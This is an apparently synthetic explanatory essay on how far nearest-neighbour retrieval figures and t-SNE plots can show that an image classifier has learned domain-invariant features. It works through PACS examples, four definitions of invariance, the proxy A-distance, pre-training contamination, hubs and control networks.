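# Nearest-neighbour retrieval and t-SNE plots as evidence that a network has learned domain-invariant features

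## Domains, embeddings and the meanings of "domain-invariant"

In machine learning, a domain is a source or style of data, such as photographs, sketches, or scans from a particular hospital. A classifier learns from examples in a few domains and then often has to work in others, where the same classes look different. Researchers call this change domain shift, and it lowers accuracy. For example, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cites systems that learn from one hospital's data and fail to generalise to other health centres.

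One common remedy is to train networks whose internal features are "domain-invariant", meaning roughly that the features depend on what an image shows and not on its source or style. Researchers often use two kinds of figure as evidence that a network has such features. The first shows the training images whose features are closest to those of an unfamiliar test image. The second is a scatter plot, made with the t-SNE algorithm, in which the classes form clusters and the domains mix. How much either figure proves depends on what "domain-invariant" means. The literature uses the term in at least four senses, and a network can satisfy one but not another.

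### Animals in photographs, paintings and sketches

PACS, an image collection introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017), is a convenient example. Its name stands for its four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The collection contains 9,991 images, according to *DICS* (Miao, Luo and Yang, 2024). Four of its seven classes are animals (dog, elephant, giraffe and horse), and the other three are guitar, house and person (*Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, 2020).

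The usual test holds one domain out. A researcher trains a network on photos, paintings and cartoons, tests it on sketches, and then repeats the test with each of the other domains held out. The held-out images are out-of-domain inputs, meaning they come from a domain absent from the training set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran this test on networks with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training images and makes no special provision for domains. The networks correctly classified 97.8% of held-out photos, 88.1% of paintings, 79.1% of sketches and 78.0% of cartoons. Some of the difference in accuracy between domains may arise because sketches and cartoons are harder for any network, so it does not measure domain shift alone.

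Domain adaptation is an easier setting, in which the researcher has labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from the target domain, where the classifier will be used. Much of the theory of invariance comes from domain adaptation, so the theory's examples tend to have one source and one target.

A held-out score counts correct answers but doesn't show how the network reached them. Miao and colleagues looked at heat maps of the image regions behind a rival method's predictions. They concluded that the method misclassified paintings because it relied on their backgrounds, and that it did so because the sketches in its training data had so much blank paper around the animal. Such a background is a confounder, a factor that is irrelevant to the true class but may be correlated with it in the data. A confounder that a model uses to predict the class is a shortcut, and concern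 about shortcuts is the main reason for looking inside the network.

### Embeddings, heads and distances

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write a classifier as the composition of two functions, $f = w \circ \phi$. The function $\phi$ covers almost the whole network and maps an image $x$ to its embedding $z = \phi(x)$, the list of activations of a chosen layer. The function $w$ is the classifier head, usually a single linear layer, which computes a score $w_k \cdot z + b_k$ for each class $k$ and predicts the class with the highest score.

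Because an embedding is a point in space, two images have a distance between them. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\lVert z - z' \rVert$. Cosine distance compares directions only:

$$1 - \frac{z \cdot z'}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert z' \rVert}.$$

The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance can change which images count as close. The point $(3,4)$ is closer to $(4,3)$ than to $(6,8)$ in Euclidean distance (1.41 versus 5), but closer to $(6,8)$ in cosine distance (0 versus 0.04) because the two lie in the same direction. Neither formula contains the head's weights $w_k$, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting retrieval results and t-SNE plots.

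The neighbour check takes an image from an unfamiliar domain, say a sketch of a giraffe, computes its embedding and lists the training images whose embeddings are closest. If these are photographs and paintings of giraffes, the researcher concludes that the embedding reflects the giraffe rather than the drawing style. For a t-SNE plot, the researcher embeds many images and uses t-SNE to lay them out in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. The researcher then shows the same layout twice, coloured once by class and once by domain. Papers rely on such plots with some confidence. *Attending to Discriminative Certainty for Domain Adaptation* (Kurmi, Kumar and Namboodiri, 2019), for example, lists t-SNE plots among the evaluations that "convincingly demonstrate" its method's effectiveness, along with ablations, significance tests and attention maps.

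### Marginal invariance

Write $X$ for a random image, $Y$ for its class, $D$ for its domain and $Z = \phi(X)$ for its embedding. Marginal invariance requires the embeddings to have the same distribution in every domain:

$$P(Z \mid D = d) = P(Z \mid D = d') \quad \text{for all } d, d'.$$

In one sense, an embedding is domain-invariant if the cloud of points from the photographs coincides with the cloud from the sketches, regardless of the points' classes. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) uses "invariant" in this sense. Its method trains a second classifier to tell source from target using the embedding, while adjusting the embedding so that this classifier fails.

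A network can meet the condition without learning useful features. If $\phi$ sends every image to the same point, the clouds coincide perfectly, but the head has no information for separating the classes. A less extreme failure is a feature that stays the same across classes as well as domains. Miao and colleagues give the example of coat texture, which dogs and giraffes share.

Requiring low error on the source domain as well does not always solve this problem. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which it fails completely. In the source domain, the input $x$ is uniform on $(-1, 0)$, with class 0 up to $-1/2$ and class 1 above it. In the target domain, $x$ is uniform on $(1, 2)$, with class 1 below $3/2$ and class 0 from there on. Applied directly to $x$, the rule "class 1 exactly when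 $x$ lies between $-1/2$ and $3/2$" makes no errors in either domain.

Now let the embedding be

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{for } x < 0 \\ x - 1 & \text{for } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

Both domains are uniformly distributed on the interval $(0, 1)$, so marginal invariance holds exactly. But class 1 fills the upper half of the interval in the source domain and the lower half in the target domain. If class 0 is "dog" and class 1 is "horse", photographed horses occupy the same half as sketched dogs.

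Take any head $h$ and any point $z$ in the interval. Apart from the boundary at $1/2$, which has no weight, the correct answer at $z$ is one class in the source and the other class in the target. So $h(z)$ is wrong in exactly one of the two domains. Averaging over the interval gives

$$\varepsilon_S(h \circ g) + \varepsilon_T(h \circ g) = 1$$

for every possible $h$, where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates on source and target. A head that is perfect on photographs is wrong on every sketch. A head that answers "horse" every time gets half of each domain wrong. Better training on the source makes the target worse, one for one.

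A scatter plot of this embedding, coloured by domain, would show perfect mixing. Anyone with target class labels would find the fault at once, because the nearest source neighbours of almost every target point have the wrong class. In domain adaptation, though, the researcher lacks those labels.

Zhao and colleagues bound the target error by the sum of three terms: the source error, a distance between the two input distributions, and a term for how far the correct labelling differs between the domains. Source training and marginal invariance shrink the first two terms but do not constrain the third. In the example, they shrink the first two by raising the third, measured in the embedding, to its maximum of 1.

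The labels in that example are reversed on purpose, and a real network need not learn such an arrangement. But when class proportions differ between domains, marginal invariance makes some error unavoidable. Suppose 80% of the photographs show dogs and 20% show horses, while the sketches have the opposite proportions. Under marginal invariance, any head must predict "dog" for the same share $p$ of images in both domains. Its error is then at least $|0.8 - p|$ on photographs and at least $|0.2 - p|$ on sketches, so the two errors sum to at least 0.6. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this type, using an information-theoretic distance between the class proportions. Their bound is looser (about 0.14 here), and they note that it isn't necessarily the tightest.

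They also looked for the effect in practice by running the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues on three collections of digit images whose class proportions differ. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept climbing. The theory predicts that pattern, although target accuracy could also decline for other reasons when a small network trains for too long. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reached the same negative conclusion about marginal invariance at about the same time.

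### Class-conditional invariance

The natural response is to compare like with like. Class-conditional invariance requires the embeddings to have the same distribution in every domain within each class:

$$P(Z \mid Y = y, D = d) = P(Z \mid Y = y, D = d') \quad \text{for all } y, d, d'.$$

Photographed dogs must occupy the same region as sketched dogs, with the same density, and likewise for horses. Formally, $I(Z; D \mid Y) = 0$, which means that once the class is known, the embedding carries no further information about the domain. The interval example fails this condition because the two groups of horses do not overlap.

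Class-conditional invariance implies marginal invariance only if the class proportions are equal in all domains. For example, suppose an embedding encodes only the class, and the dogs and horses are split 80/20 as before. The two domains are identical within each class, but four fifths of the photographs are at the "dog" point and only one fifth of the sketches are. The embedding is therefore not marginally invariant, even though it is ideal for classification.

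*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a drawback of class-conditional invariance. An embedding that is class-conditionally invariant across all domains has to suppress any clue to the class that appears in only some of them. For example, a giraffe's brown patches help identify it in photographs and paintings but are missing from most line drawings, so the embedding would have to suppress them.

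The condition is also too weak to guarantee success in a new domain. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) gives a numerical counterexample. The class depends only on a measurement of shape, $x_c$, and is 1 if $x_c \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Instead of $x_c$ itself, the network receives $x_1 = x_c + \alpha_d$ and $x_2 = \alpha_d$, where the offset $\alpha_d$ is 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 0 in the test domain.

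The two training domains also contain somewhat different animals:

| | Domain 1 ($\alpha = 1$) | Domain 2 ($\alpha = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_c$ in class 1 | uniform on (1, 3) | uniform on (0, 2) |
| $x_c$ in class 0 | uniform on (−2, 0) | uniform on (−3, −1) |
| $x_1$ in class 1 | uniform on (2, 4) | uniform on (2, 4) |
| $x_1$ in class 0 | uniform on (−1, 1) | uniform on (−1, 1) |

The differences in $x_c$ and in the offset cancel, so the embedding $\phi(x) = x_1$ satisfies class-conditional invariance exactly. The head "class 1 if $x_1 \ge 1.5$" is perfect on both training domains. In the test domain $x_1$ equals $x_c$, which is uniform on $(0, 2)$ for class 1 and on $(-2, 0)$ for class 0. There the head classifies all of class 0 correctly but only a quarter of class 1, so its overall accuracy is 62.5%. The embedding $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $x_c$, would have given 100% accuracy in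 every domain, even though it violates class-conditional invariance because the animals differ between domains.

### Paired invariance

Both conditions so far concern distributions, and a distribution can stay the same while every individual in it moves. Paired invariance follows individuals. If $x$ and $x'$ show the same object in two domains, their embeddings should nearly coincide:

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \approx 0.$$

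Mahajan and colleagues argue for this condition, using "object" to mean a set of inputs that share the features which determine the class. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) defines the exact version as $g(x) = g(x')$ for any two inputs that differ only in domain-dependent content and noise. For PACS, testing the condition would mean comparing a photograph of a giraffe with a faithful sketch of the same giraffe.

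The embedding $x_1$ fails the paired test because moving an animal from domain 1 to domain 2 increases $x_1$ by 1. An animal with $x_c = -0.3$ has $x_1 = 0.7$ in domain 1, and the head correctly puts it in class 0. In domain 2 the same animal has $x_1 = 1.7$, and the head wrongly puts it in class 1. This error never appears in training because domain 2 happens to contain no such animal. The embedding $x_1 - x_2$ passes the paired test but fails the class-conditional and marginal tests.

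Mahajan and colleagues also built a synthetic data set with one feature whose link to the class is stable and a simpler feature whose link breaks in the test domain. Methods that match class-conditional distributions reached between 55.9% and 64.7% on the test domain, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training. Matching inputs from different domains that share the same value of the stable feature reached 77.8%. The comparison is uneven because this method had access to the stable feature, which the others had to discover, but it does show how much the right pairs help. Such pairs are rare. PACS has none, because its sketches do not depict the particular animals in its photographs. Researchers usually create pairs by altering an image, for example by rotating or recolouring it.

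### Functional invariance

The fourth meaning drops the embedding and looks only at the output. Let $x(d)$ be the image as it would have looked in domain $d$, with everything else unchanged. Functional invariance requires

$$f(x(d)) = f(x(d')) \quad \text{for all } d, d'.$$

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property in these terms and call it counterfactual invariance. One of their examples is a program that lacks this property. It rates film reviews, and its rating changes when a comedy actor's name is replaced with a romantic lead's. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar condition, $f(x) = f(G(x, e))$, where $G$ is a model of how an image changes from one environment to another. A classifier that meets this condition labels a cluster of cells the same way whichever hospital took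 the picture.

If the paired embeddings coincide exactly, functional invariance follows because the head receives identical inputs, but it may not follow if they only nearly coincide. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate that ranges from 0 to 10 across animals and a second that is 0 for photographs and 0.1 for sketches. A photograph and a sketch of the same animal are then 0.1 apart, a hundredth of the spread between animals, and any distance-based check would treat them as a match. But if the head's score is the first coordinate plus 100 times the second, switching from photograph to sketch changes the score by 10, as much as moving across the first coordinate's whole range.

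The reverse case matters as much in practice. If the second coordinate is 0 for photographs and 50 for sketches, and the head gives it a weight of zero, the output never changes with style. Functional invariance is then perfect, but all three conditions on the embedding fail badly.

Most people want functional invariance, but ordinary data cannot establish it because nobody observes the same animal in every domain. Veitch and colleagues derive signatures of it that can be checked in observed data. If the class causes the features, as an animal's species plausibly causes the look of its picture, then a functionally invariant output must be independent of the domain within each class. If the features cause the label, and class and domain are associated only through a common cause, the output must be independent of the domain overall. These are the class-conditional and marginal conditions again,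 applied to the output. The two are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information. Even the right one is necessary but not sufficient for functional invariance, because it constrains the distribution of outputs rather than the output for each image.

With equal class proportions in every row except the third, the cases compare as follows.

| Embedding and head | Marginal | Class-conditional | Paired | Functional |
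|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for every image | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shared interval with reversed labels, head perfect on the source | yes | no | no | no |
| Class and nothing else, unequal class proportions | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $x_1$, threshold at 1.5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| $x_1 - x_2$, threshold at 0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Small style coordinate, large weight | no | no | yes | no |
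| Large style coordinate, zero weight | no | no | no | yes |

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses "invariant" in a sense different from these four, to describe an embedding on which the same head is optimal in every domain. The reversed labels also violate this condition.

### Proxy A-distance

Marginal invariance has a standard numerical measure, the proxy A-distance, which *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) credits to work by Ben-David and colleagues from 2006. The recipe is short. Take equal numbers of embeddings from two domains, label one set 0 and the other 1, and train a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart. Measure its error $e$ on the rest. The proxy A-distance is

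$$\hat{d}_A = 2(1 - 2e).$$

If the classifier does no better than chance, $e = 0.5$ and the distance is 0. If it misclassifies one embedding in twenty, $e = 0.05$ and the distance is $2(1 - 0.1) = 1.8$. If it makes no errors, the distance is 2, the maximum.

The formula approximates a theoretical quantity, which is twice the largest gap that any classifier in a given family can produce between how often it outputs "1" on one domain and how often it does on the other. The result therefore depends on the family. Ganin and colleagues train either a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates groups with a flat boundary) or a deeper network. If the photographs formed a ring around the sketches, the linear classifier would separate them poorly and the measured distance would be small, while a deeper network would separate them easily. A low value shows only that this kind of classifier,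 with this much data, could not separate the domains.

Proxy A-distance tests only the marginal meaning of "domain-invariant". In the example of the interval with reversed labels, the distance is 0 even though the embedding ruins classification. For the embedding that contains only the class, with 80% dogs among the photographs and 20% among the sketches, the domain classifier can guess "photograph" for every dog and "sketch" for every horse. It errs on 20% of the images, so the distance is 1.2 even though the embedding contains no trace of style. Computing the distance separately within each class would correct this and make it a test of class-conditional invariance. For the embedding with a large style coordinate of zero weight, the distance is 2 even though the output does not depend on style.

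### Decodable, dominant, relied on

That last case involves three properties that a feature such as drawing style can have independently. A feature is decodable if a separately trained classifier can recover it from the embedding, and a high proxy A-distance means that the domain is decodable. A feature is dominant if it accounts for much of the distance between embeddings, since that distance determines which embeddings are neighbours. The model relies on a feature to the degree that changing only that feature changes the output. Functional invariance means that the model does not rely on the domain.

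Networks often contain many decodable features that they don't use. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks to classify images by shape, colour or texture, with the other two features unrelated to the label. The irrelevant features were harder to decode after training than before, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance. Colour could be decoded perfectly from the upper layers of an untrained network. So the presence of style in an embedding is weak evidence that the network learned to use it.

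Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used interventions to separate decodability from causal influence in a network that counts objects in simple synthetic images. The network keeps a list of activations for each image patch and another that serves as a summary. In the final layers, a linear classifier could read the total count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from another image left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, the count was hard to decode from the same patches, but replacing their activations could flip the prediction from 1 to 2. The final-layer result is partly due to the network's design, since its head reads only the summary. The middle-layer result is more surprising because it means that a network may rely on a feature even when a classifier fails to decode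 it. For language models, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, likewise found that the features aligned with a decoder's direction need not be the ones that drive behaviour.

A feature can also dominate an embedding without the network relying on it more than on other features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks reported both with perfect accuracy on new data, through separate outputs, so the two features had equivalent roles. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues later reported in *Representation biases* (2025) that the easy feature explains over 50%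 of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one around 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clean clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one.

The average squared Euclidean distance between two random embeddings is twice their total variance, so a feature with 50% of the variance contributes ten times as much to that distance as a feature with 5%. The networks in these experiments were small and had artificial inputs, though the same researchers report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers. If drawing style were the hard feature, the nearest neighbours of a sketched giraffe could be almost all photographed giraffes, even if the head depended on style as heavily as on shape. If style were the easy feature and had no weight in the head, the neighbours would be other sketches, of every kind of animal,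 even though style would not affect the classification.

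## Retrieving the nearest training images for an unfamiliar input

A well-known early example of the neighbour check is in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), which introduced AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto. One figure shows five test images, each beside the six training images whose embeddings were closest to its own by Euclidean distance. Each embedding was the list of 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer. The training set held about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.

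The Toronto team pointed out that the retrieved images were generally not close to the test image pixel by pixel. The dogs and elephants, for example, appeared in a variety of poses. The team concluded that the higher layers of the network "consider" such images similar, meaning only that the Euclidean distance between their feature vectors is small. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the figure was not evidence about unfamiliar domains, and the team did not claim it was.

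Later papers use the same kind of figure for domain shift. *Beyond Seen Bounds* (2026) shows the top five matches on PACS and other datasets, alongside t-SNE plots, and describes its task as capturing "domain-invariant patterns" from a single source domain. *DUDE* (2025) shows the top ten, with correct matches bordered in green and incorrect ones in red, and t-SNE plots coloured by class and by domain. In *Unsupervised Feature Representation Learning for Domain-generalized Cross-domain Image Retrieval*, Hu, Zhang and Lee show the top ten matches from six methods and conclude that their own is best.

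### The procedure

The image whose neighbours a researcher wants is the query, and the images searched are the gallery. The check has seven steps:

1. Choose a layer, usually the last one before the classifier head.
2. Decide whether to normalise the embeddings, which means dividing each one by its length so that only its direction counts.
3. Choose a distance, usually Euclidean or cosine.
4. Choose the gallery and compute an embedding for every image in it.
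5. Remove the query itself and any near-duplicates, such as another crop of the same picture. Even a comparison of raw pixels might find those.
6. Sort the gallery by distance to the query and keep the $k$ closest images. Five and ten are common values of $k$.
7. Display the query beside its neighbours, ideally with the class, domain and distance of each.

Hudson and Smith (2023), in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, give a formal version for searches across domains. They scale every embedding to length 1 and rank the gallery by Euclidean distance. For embeddings of length 1,

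$$\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, z \cdot z',$$

which is twice the cosine distance. After normalisation, then, Euclidean and cosine distance put the gallery in the same order.

The choice of layer matters more. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, measured how often the single nearest training image belonged to the class the network predicted. They used 1,000 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes). On CIFAR-10 the two agreed for 33% of images in the first layer, 76% after the three main blocks and 88% in the last layer. On MNIST agreement rose from 96% to 99.8%.

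*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies a similar idea to single images using prediction depth, the number of hidden layers after which the vote of an image's neighbours consistently agrees with the network's final prediction. An image with a large prediction depth can have neighbours of the wrong class in most layers and of the predicted class in the last. A figure drawn only from the last layer therefore tends to show the best class matches of any layer.

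*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the list of neighbours depends on training. For each test image, the study ranked the training images by closeness, once with a trained network and once with one that had random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the list reveals little about what the network learned. Euclidean and cosine distance passed this test in the last hidden layer but failed when the embedding combined all the hidden layers. The dot product $z \cdot z'$ failed in both cases.

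### The argument behind the figure

Papers seldom spell out how the figure supports a claim of domain invariance. The argument needs something like these steps:

1. The query comes from a domain that is new to the network.
2. Its nearest neighbours belong to its class.
3. The neighbours differ from it in style.
4. Closeness in the embedding means that the network treats the images as alike.
5. Therefore the network classifies the query by features that do not depend on the domain.

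Each step can fail even when the figure looks perfect.

### Whether the domain is new

When a researcher trains a network on the photos, paintings and cartoons in PACS, the dataset's sketches count as a new domain. But most researchers start with a network already trained on a much larger collection (pre-training), then adjust it on their own data (fine-tuning). The pre-training collection may include sketches even when the researcher holds them out of fine-tuning.

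*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measures this problem for CLIP, a widely used model that learns from images and their captions. It distinguishes sample contamination, where the training set contains copies or near-copies of the test images, from domain contamination, where the training set contains other images in the same style. Removing duplicates fixes only sample contamination.

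Researchers labelled 19,000 images by hand from a deduplicated web collection of 200 million, and used most of them to train a classifier to distinguish natural images from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At a strict threshold, the classifier identified at least 7.9% of the web collection as renditions, or about 16 million images. An earlier attempt to decontaminate the collection had removed images that closely resembled the test sets, but left about 11 million renditions. Even ImageNet's training set, which was used to train AlexNet and many later pre-trained networks, was at least 0.4% renditions, or about 5,000 images.

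To find out how much this exposure matters, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images that differed in their share of renditions:

| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.6% | 40.7% |

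Removing renditions from the training data reduced accuracy on renditions by almost half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. The model trained on natural images still recognised some renditions, so it generalised across styles, though much less than the usual CLIP scores suggest.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (ICLR 2025), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues examined methods that fine-tune CLIP on some domains and test it on another. They found evidence that the pre-training data included the test domains. They scored every test image by how close its embedding, before any fine-tuning, was to the embedding of its correct label (for example, "a photo of a giraffe"). CLIPood, one of the strongest methods, correctly classified 84.7% of high-scoring images and 57.1% of low-scoring ones. Some of this gap comes from the images themselves, because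 a network that had trained on the test domain also did worse on low-scoring images (75.8% versus 91.0%), but its gap was only about half as large.

In their tests on PACS, CLIP with no fine-tuning classified 97.0% of images correctly, and CLIPood classified 96.8%. If a researcher fine-tunes CLIP on photos, paintings and cartoons and finds that a sketched giraffe's nearest neighbours are photographed giraffes, the fine-tuning may have contributed nothing. The embedding might still be domain-invariant in one of the senses above, but the model had probably already seen sketches and photos with the same captions, so the result is weak evidence about a style it has never seen.

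### What a class match adds to accuracy

If all five neighbours of a sketched giraffe are giraffes, the embedding clearly contains information about the class. PACS has seven classes of roughly similar size, so five random images would all match the query's class only about once in 17,000 tries. But if the network classified the sketch correctly, we already knew that the embedding contained class information.

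The overlap with accuracy has a simple bound. Let $y$ be the true class of a query, $\hat{y}$ the network's prediction and $c$ the class of the nearest neighbour. A query can count as a class match but not as a correct prediction, or the reverse, only if $c$ and $\hat{y}$ differ. So

$$\bigl| P(c = y) - P(\hat{y} = y) \bigr| \le P(c \ne \hat{y}).$$

Given the agreement rates that Yadav and Chaudhuri found in the last layer, the rate of class matches must be within 0.2 percentage points of the network's accuracy on MNIST and within 12 points of it on CIFAR-10. Their test images came from familiar domains, and agreement may be lower on unfamiliar ones.

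*Unsupervised Domain Generalization by Learning a Bridge Across Domains* (2021) allows a rough comparison between nearest-neighbour retrieval and a linear classifier on unfamiliar domains. The paper trained a network without class labels, then classified images from each held-out PACS domain in two ways, by a vote of the nearest labelled images from the other domains and by a linear classifier trained on the same labelled images. With labels for 10% of the source images, the vote averaged 51.1% accuracy and the linear classifier 55.5%. The gap was between 2 and 6 percentage points in every domain. These similar accuracies give no sign that neighbours provide much information beyond the classifier's score, though they do not prove that the two methods agree on individual images.

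Hanawa and colleagues count a neighbour as valid if it belongs to the class that the network predicted, even if that prediction was wrong. If the network takes a sketched giraffe for a dog, for example, the sketch's neighbours should be dogs. Neighbours found by Euclidean or cosine distance in the last hidden layer passed this test for about 88% of images. Neighbours found from raw pixels passed it for 62% to 67%, so even a fairly high rate of class matches may not require a network.

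Neighbours are more informative when they show something that accuracy does not. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes of a data set into two groups and trained networks to tell only the groups apart. The last hidden layer distinguished the two groups well, but an image's nearest neighbour in that layer came from the same original class 63% to 64% of the time, about the same as for raw pixels. A researcher who wants to learn about pose, background or drawing style from the neighbours has to look at those properties directly, and the neighbours of misclassified queries are often the most useful.

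### A gallery in which the check can fail

The usual version of this check is flawed because the gallery contains no images in the query's style. If the query is a sketch and the gallery holds only photos, paintings and cartoons, every neighbour will differ from the query in style, whatever the network has learned. That difference is therefore not evidence that the network ignores style, since a sketch of the wrong animal might have ranked first if the gallery had included one.

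Nearest-neighbour retrieval can be misleading. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for style (0 for photographs, 30 for cartoons, 50 for sketches) and one for the animal (0 for giraffes, 5 for dogs), so style accounts for most of the distance between images. The query is a sketched giraffe, at (50, 0).

| Gallery image | Position | Distance from the query |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon giraffe | (30, 0) | 20.0 |
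| Cartoon dog | (30, 5) | 20.6 |
| Photographed giraffe | (0, 0) | 50.0 |
| Photographed dog | (0, 5) | 50.2 |
| Held-out sketch of a dog | (50, 5) | 5.0 |

If the gallery holds only the training domains, cartoon giraffes rank closest to a sketched giraffe, and the features appear to be domain-invariant. Style adds the same amount to the distance of every cartoon, so the animal decides the order among them. When the gallery also includes held-out sketches, sketched dogs rank first, which shows that style affects the distance more than the animal does. Listing the best matches separately for each domain would hide this again, because images from different domains would not be ranked against each other. Even the training-only gallery gives one warning sign, since all the nearest neighbours come from the single domain most like sketches.

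The remedy is to add images to the retrieval set that come from the query's own domain but were not used in training. Sketched giraffes will then tend to appear near the top. The researcher should leave these out or skip them in the ranking, because they would be close to the query whether the embedding reflected the animal or the style. The useful comparison is between giraffes in other styles and sketches of other animals. Counting which of these ranks higher over many queries provides a measurement rather than just an illustration.

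The two groups of candidate images should also be the same size. With 600 sketches of other animals and 100 giraffes in other styles, six out of seven neighbours would be sketches on average even if the distances were random. The domain labels need checking too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that in several popular test sets at least 5% of the images belonged to the opposite domain, so a neighbour from the "painting" folder may be a photograph.

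Searching only another domain is sensible when the task requires it. Hudson and Smith want to find photographs that match a sketch, so their gallery contains only photographs. The design becomes a flaw when someone treats a good result as evidence that style has little influence on the embedding.

The mixed gallery is a stricter test, but failing it is evidence only that the embedding is not invariant. The classifier's predictions may still not depend on style, as in the earlier example where the embedding has a large style coordinate but the classifier gives it zero weight.

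### How close the nearest image is

Every query has a nearest neighbour, even if the query is random noise. A row of thumbnails does not show whether the nearest image is very close to the query or only closer than the rest. In the example above, the nearest cartoon giraffe is 20 units away, which is four times the distance between a giraffe and a dog in the same style.

*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a degree of similarity is hard to interpret. A distance of 20 means little by itself, but a researcher can compare it with the distances for held-out images from the training domains. If the nearest neighbour is typically at a distance of 4 for a held-out photograph and 20 for a sketch, the sketches lie well outside the region that the training images occupy. The class matches may be real, but marginal and class-conditional invariance both look doubtful.

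Hudson and Smith prefer ranks to distances for improving their search results. Ranks are less sensitive to extreme values and require no assumptions about how distances are distributed. They suit retrieval, where only the order matters, but they discard the distances needed to support a claim that two domains share the same region of the embedding.

A short distance to the nearest training image does not guarantee a correct prediction. For each test image, Teterwak and colleagues found the nearest image in a pre-training collection of 400 million, then grouped the test images by their similarity to that neighbour. This similarity only weakly predicted the accuracy of a fine-tuned model. How well CLIP matched the test image with its label before fine-tuning predicted accuracy much better.

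It is also unclear how much the prediction depends on the neighbours. *DNN or k-NN* (2018) compared networks with a vote of the 30 nearest training images and presented the results as initial evidence that a network that generalises relies on those neighbours. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) builds on a similar intuition by checking at each layer whether the training data support the network's prediction, and calibrates its confidence accordingly.

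Yadav and Chaudhuri tested the connection more directly by removing between 1 and 20 of a test image's nearest neighbours from the training set, training a new network from scratch and checking whether the prediction for that image changed. On MNIST it changed for at most 1% of test images. On CIFAR-10 it changed for 19% to 23%, but removing 20 neighbours had no more effect than removing one, and the average loss on the test images went down. Retraining can change some predictions even when the data stay the same, so much of the CIFAR-10 effect may have nothing to do with the missing neighbours. The nearest neighbours show where the query landed in the embedding, but they do not identify the training images that caused the prediction.

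### Hubs

Some gallery images are neighbours of almost everything. Researchers call them hubs, and they can make a neighbour figure look better than it should.

To see how hubs arise, take a gallery image with embedding $g$ and average its squared distance over all queries $q$. If $\mu$ is the mean of the query embeddings, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q - g \rVert^2 = \lVert g - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert q - \mu \rVert^2.$$

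The last term is the same for every gallery image, so the images closest to the average query have an advantage for all queries. In an embedding with thousands of dimensions, the distances from a query to different gallery images often vary little, so a small advantage can put the same image into many queries' lists of nearest neighbours.

Domain shift can make this worse. If style moves all sketches in the same direction, the few photographs on that side are close to every sketch. These might be pictures of single animals on a white background. If one of them shows a giraffe, retrieval will look correct in a figure that uses only giraffe sketches as queries, even though the same photograph is also retrieved for sketches of dogs and horses.

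The dot product can also create hubs through embedding length. It equals the cosine of the angle between two embeddings times both of their lengths, so gallery images with long embeddings can rank high for many different queries. Normalising the embeddings removes the effect of length, but images whose embeddings point in the same direction as the average query still have an advantage.

Hubs are easy to detect by counting how many neighbour lists each image appears in. With 200 queries, five neighbours per query and a gallery of 5,000 images, the average image appears in 0.2 lists, so an image that appears in 60 is a hub. Including queries from every class and reporting how many different images appear among the neighbours would expose most hubs.

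### Control networks

A figure showing nearest neighbours is more informative beside the same figure from a network that is expected to fail. The simplest control is an untrained network with the same architecture, since any class matches it produces come from the pixels and the architecture. For a fine-tuned network, the same network before fine-tuning is a more demanding control. If CLIP already places the sketched giraffe among photographed giraffes, the result can't be attributed to the fine-tuning method.

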